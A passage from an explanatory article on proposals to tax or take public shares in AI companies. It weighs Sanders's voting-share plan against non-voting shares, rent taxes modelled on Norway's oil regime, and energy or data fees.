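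A government with shares could regulate both too little and too much, though Bruenig finds it contradictory to predict both. It might overlook a company's safety problems while making the company's chatbot flatter the president. Bruenig's examples also weaken his case for public ownership, because a government that can already shut down a model has less need for votes on the company's board. He answers that ownership allows finer and faster control than legislation. That is probably true, but its usefulness depends on who is in charge. Sanders tries to limit this risk with a seven-member commission, which the president would nominate from a bipartisan list and the Senate would confirm.

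But taxes create the same conflict of interest as shares. A government that taxes profits at 21 percent earns more when the companies do well, and one that taxes data centres' electricity earns more when they use more of it. The more money a government expects from an industry, in whatever form, the harder it may find it to restrain that industry. Norway's experience is mixed, though, as it has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil platforms since 1991 despite its large stake in the oil industry.

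A government could take a share of companies' profits without taking control of them. Baker has argued for years that companies should pay their taxes in non-voting shares. The government would receive the same dividends as other shareholders, but politicians would get no say in how a company was run. Companies also couldn't avoid the tax by hiding profits abroad. This would satisfy people who want the public to share in AI's gains, but not Sanders, who wants voting shares.

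### The effect on investment

Free-market critics also fear that a tax on shares would discourage investment. A one-time tax can't undo data centres that companies have already built, so in theory it does little harm, provided investors believe that Congress will never repeat it. Suppose an investor can put $15 million into a start-up, with a one in five chance that her stake will be worth $100 million. The average payoff is $20 million, so the investment is worthwhile. If she expects the government to take half of a successful company, the average payoff falls to $10 million and she will put her money elsewhere.

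The $200 million threshold would make this worse. A company with $199 million in receipts would keep all its shares, while one with $201 million would lose half. Companies near the threshold would have reason to stop growing or split up. A tax that started at a low rate and rose with company size would avoid the sudden jump.

DeHaven's more basic objection is that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The US government didn't own the knowledge in AI models, so it can't sell that knowledge as Norway sells oil. This is a good argument against describing the fund as the proceeds of a public asset, but a weak one against a tax, because governments can tax things they don't own, such as wages.

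### Taxing profits without claiming a debt

A well-designed tax on rents could raise money from AI companies with much less effect on investment than a royalty on revenue, like the one India is considering. Suppose investors spend $10 billion on a new model and need a 10 percent return, so they won't proceed unless they expect at least $11 billion. If the model brings in $15 billion, the extra $4 billion is rent. A 50 percent tax on the rent would take $2 billion and leave them with $13 billion, still more than they needed. If the model brought in exactly $11 billion, they would owe no tax on rent, but a royalty would leave them with less than they needed.

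Norway taxes oil roughly this way. Companies pay a combined rate of 78 percent on their profits, but they can deduct what they invest, and they have kept drilling. AI would be harder to tax because a developer's staff and new data centres, unlike an oilfield, can often move to another country. It would also be hard to tell rent from the reward for taking a risk. If nine AI companies fail for each one that succeeds, the winner's huge profit partly makes up for the others' losses. A fair rent tax would therefore have to refund some of the failed companies' losses, as Norway does.

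Sanders's tax would immediately take a share of a company's expected future profits, while taxes on profits or rents would also raise little from a developer that makes no profit. But they could still collect part of the profits later if the company earns them. If it never does, the public will not have spent a decade expecting a dividend from a company with little to share.

There are good reasons for such a tax even if developers owe nothing for their training data. One is insurance. Nobody knows which jobs AI will eliminate, so people might reasonably agree to tax the industry's profits to support whoever loses their job. Another is that very large fortunes give their owners political power, which a democracy may want to limit. Schneier's reasoning has moved in this direction. In 2023 he proposed an AI fee as payment for people's data, but three years later he and Nathan Sanders recommended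 an energy tax as payment for the disruption AI causes.

Supporters may still prefer to speak of a debt, because people resent taxes less when they think the taxpayer owes the money. But if the money belonged to contributors, a government would have no right to spend it on schools or unemployment benefits, and would have to send much of it abroad.
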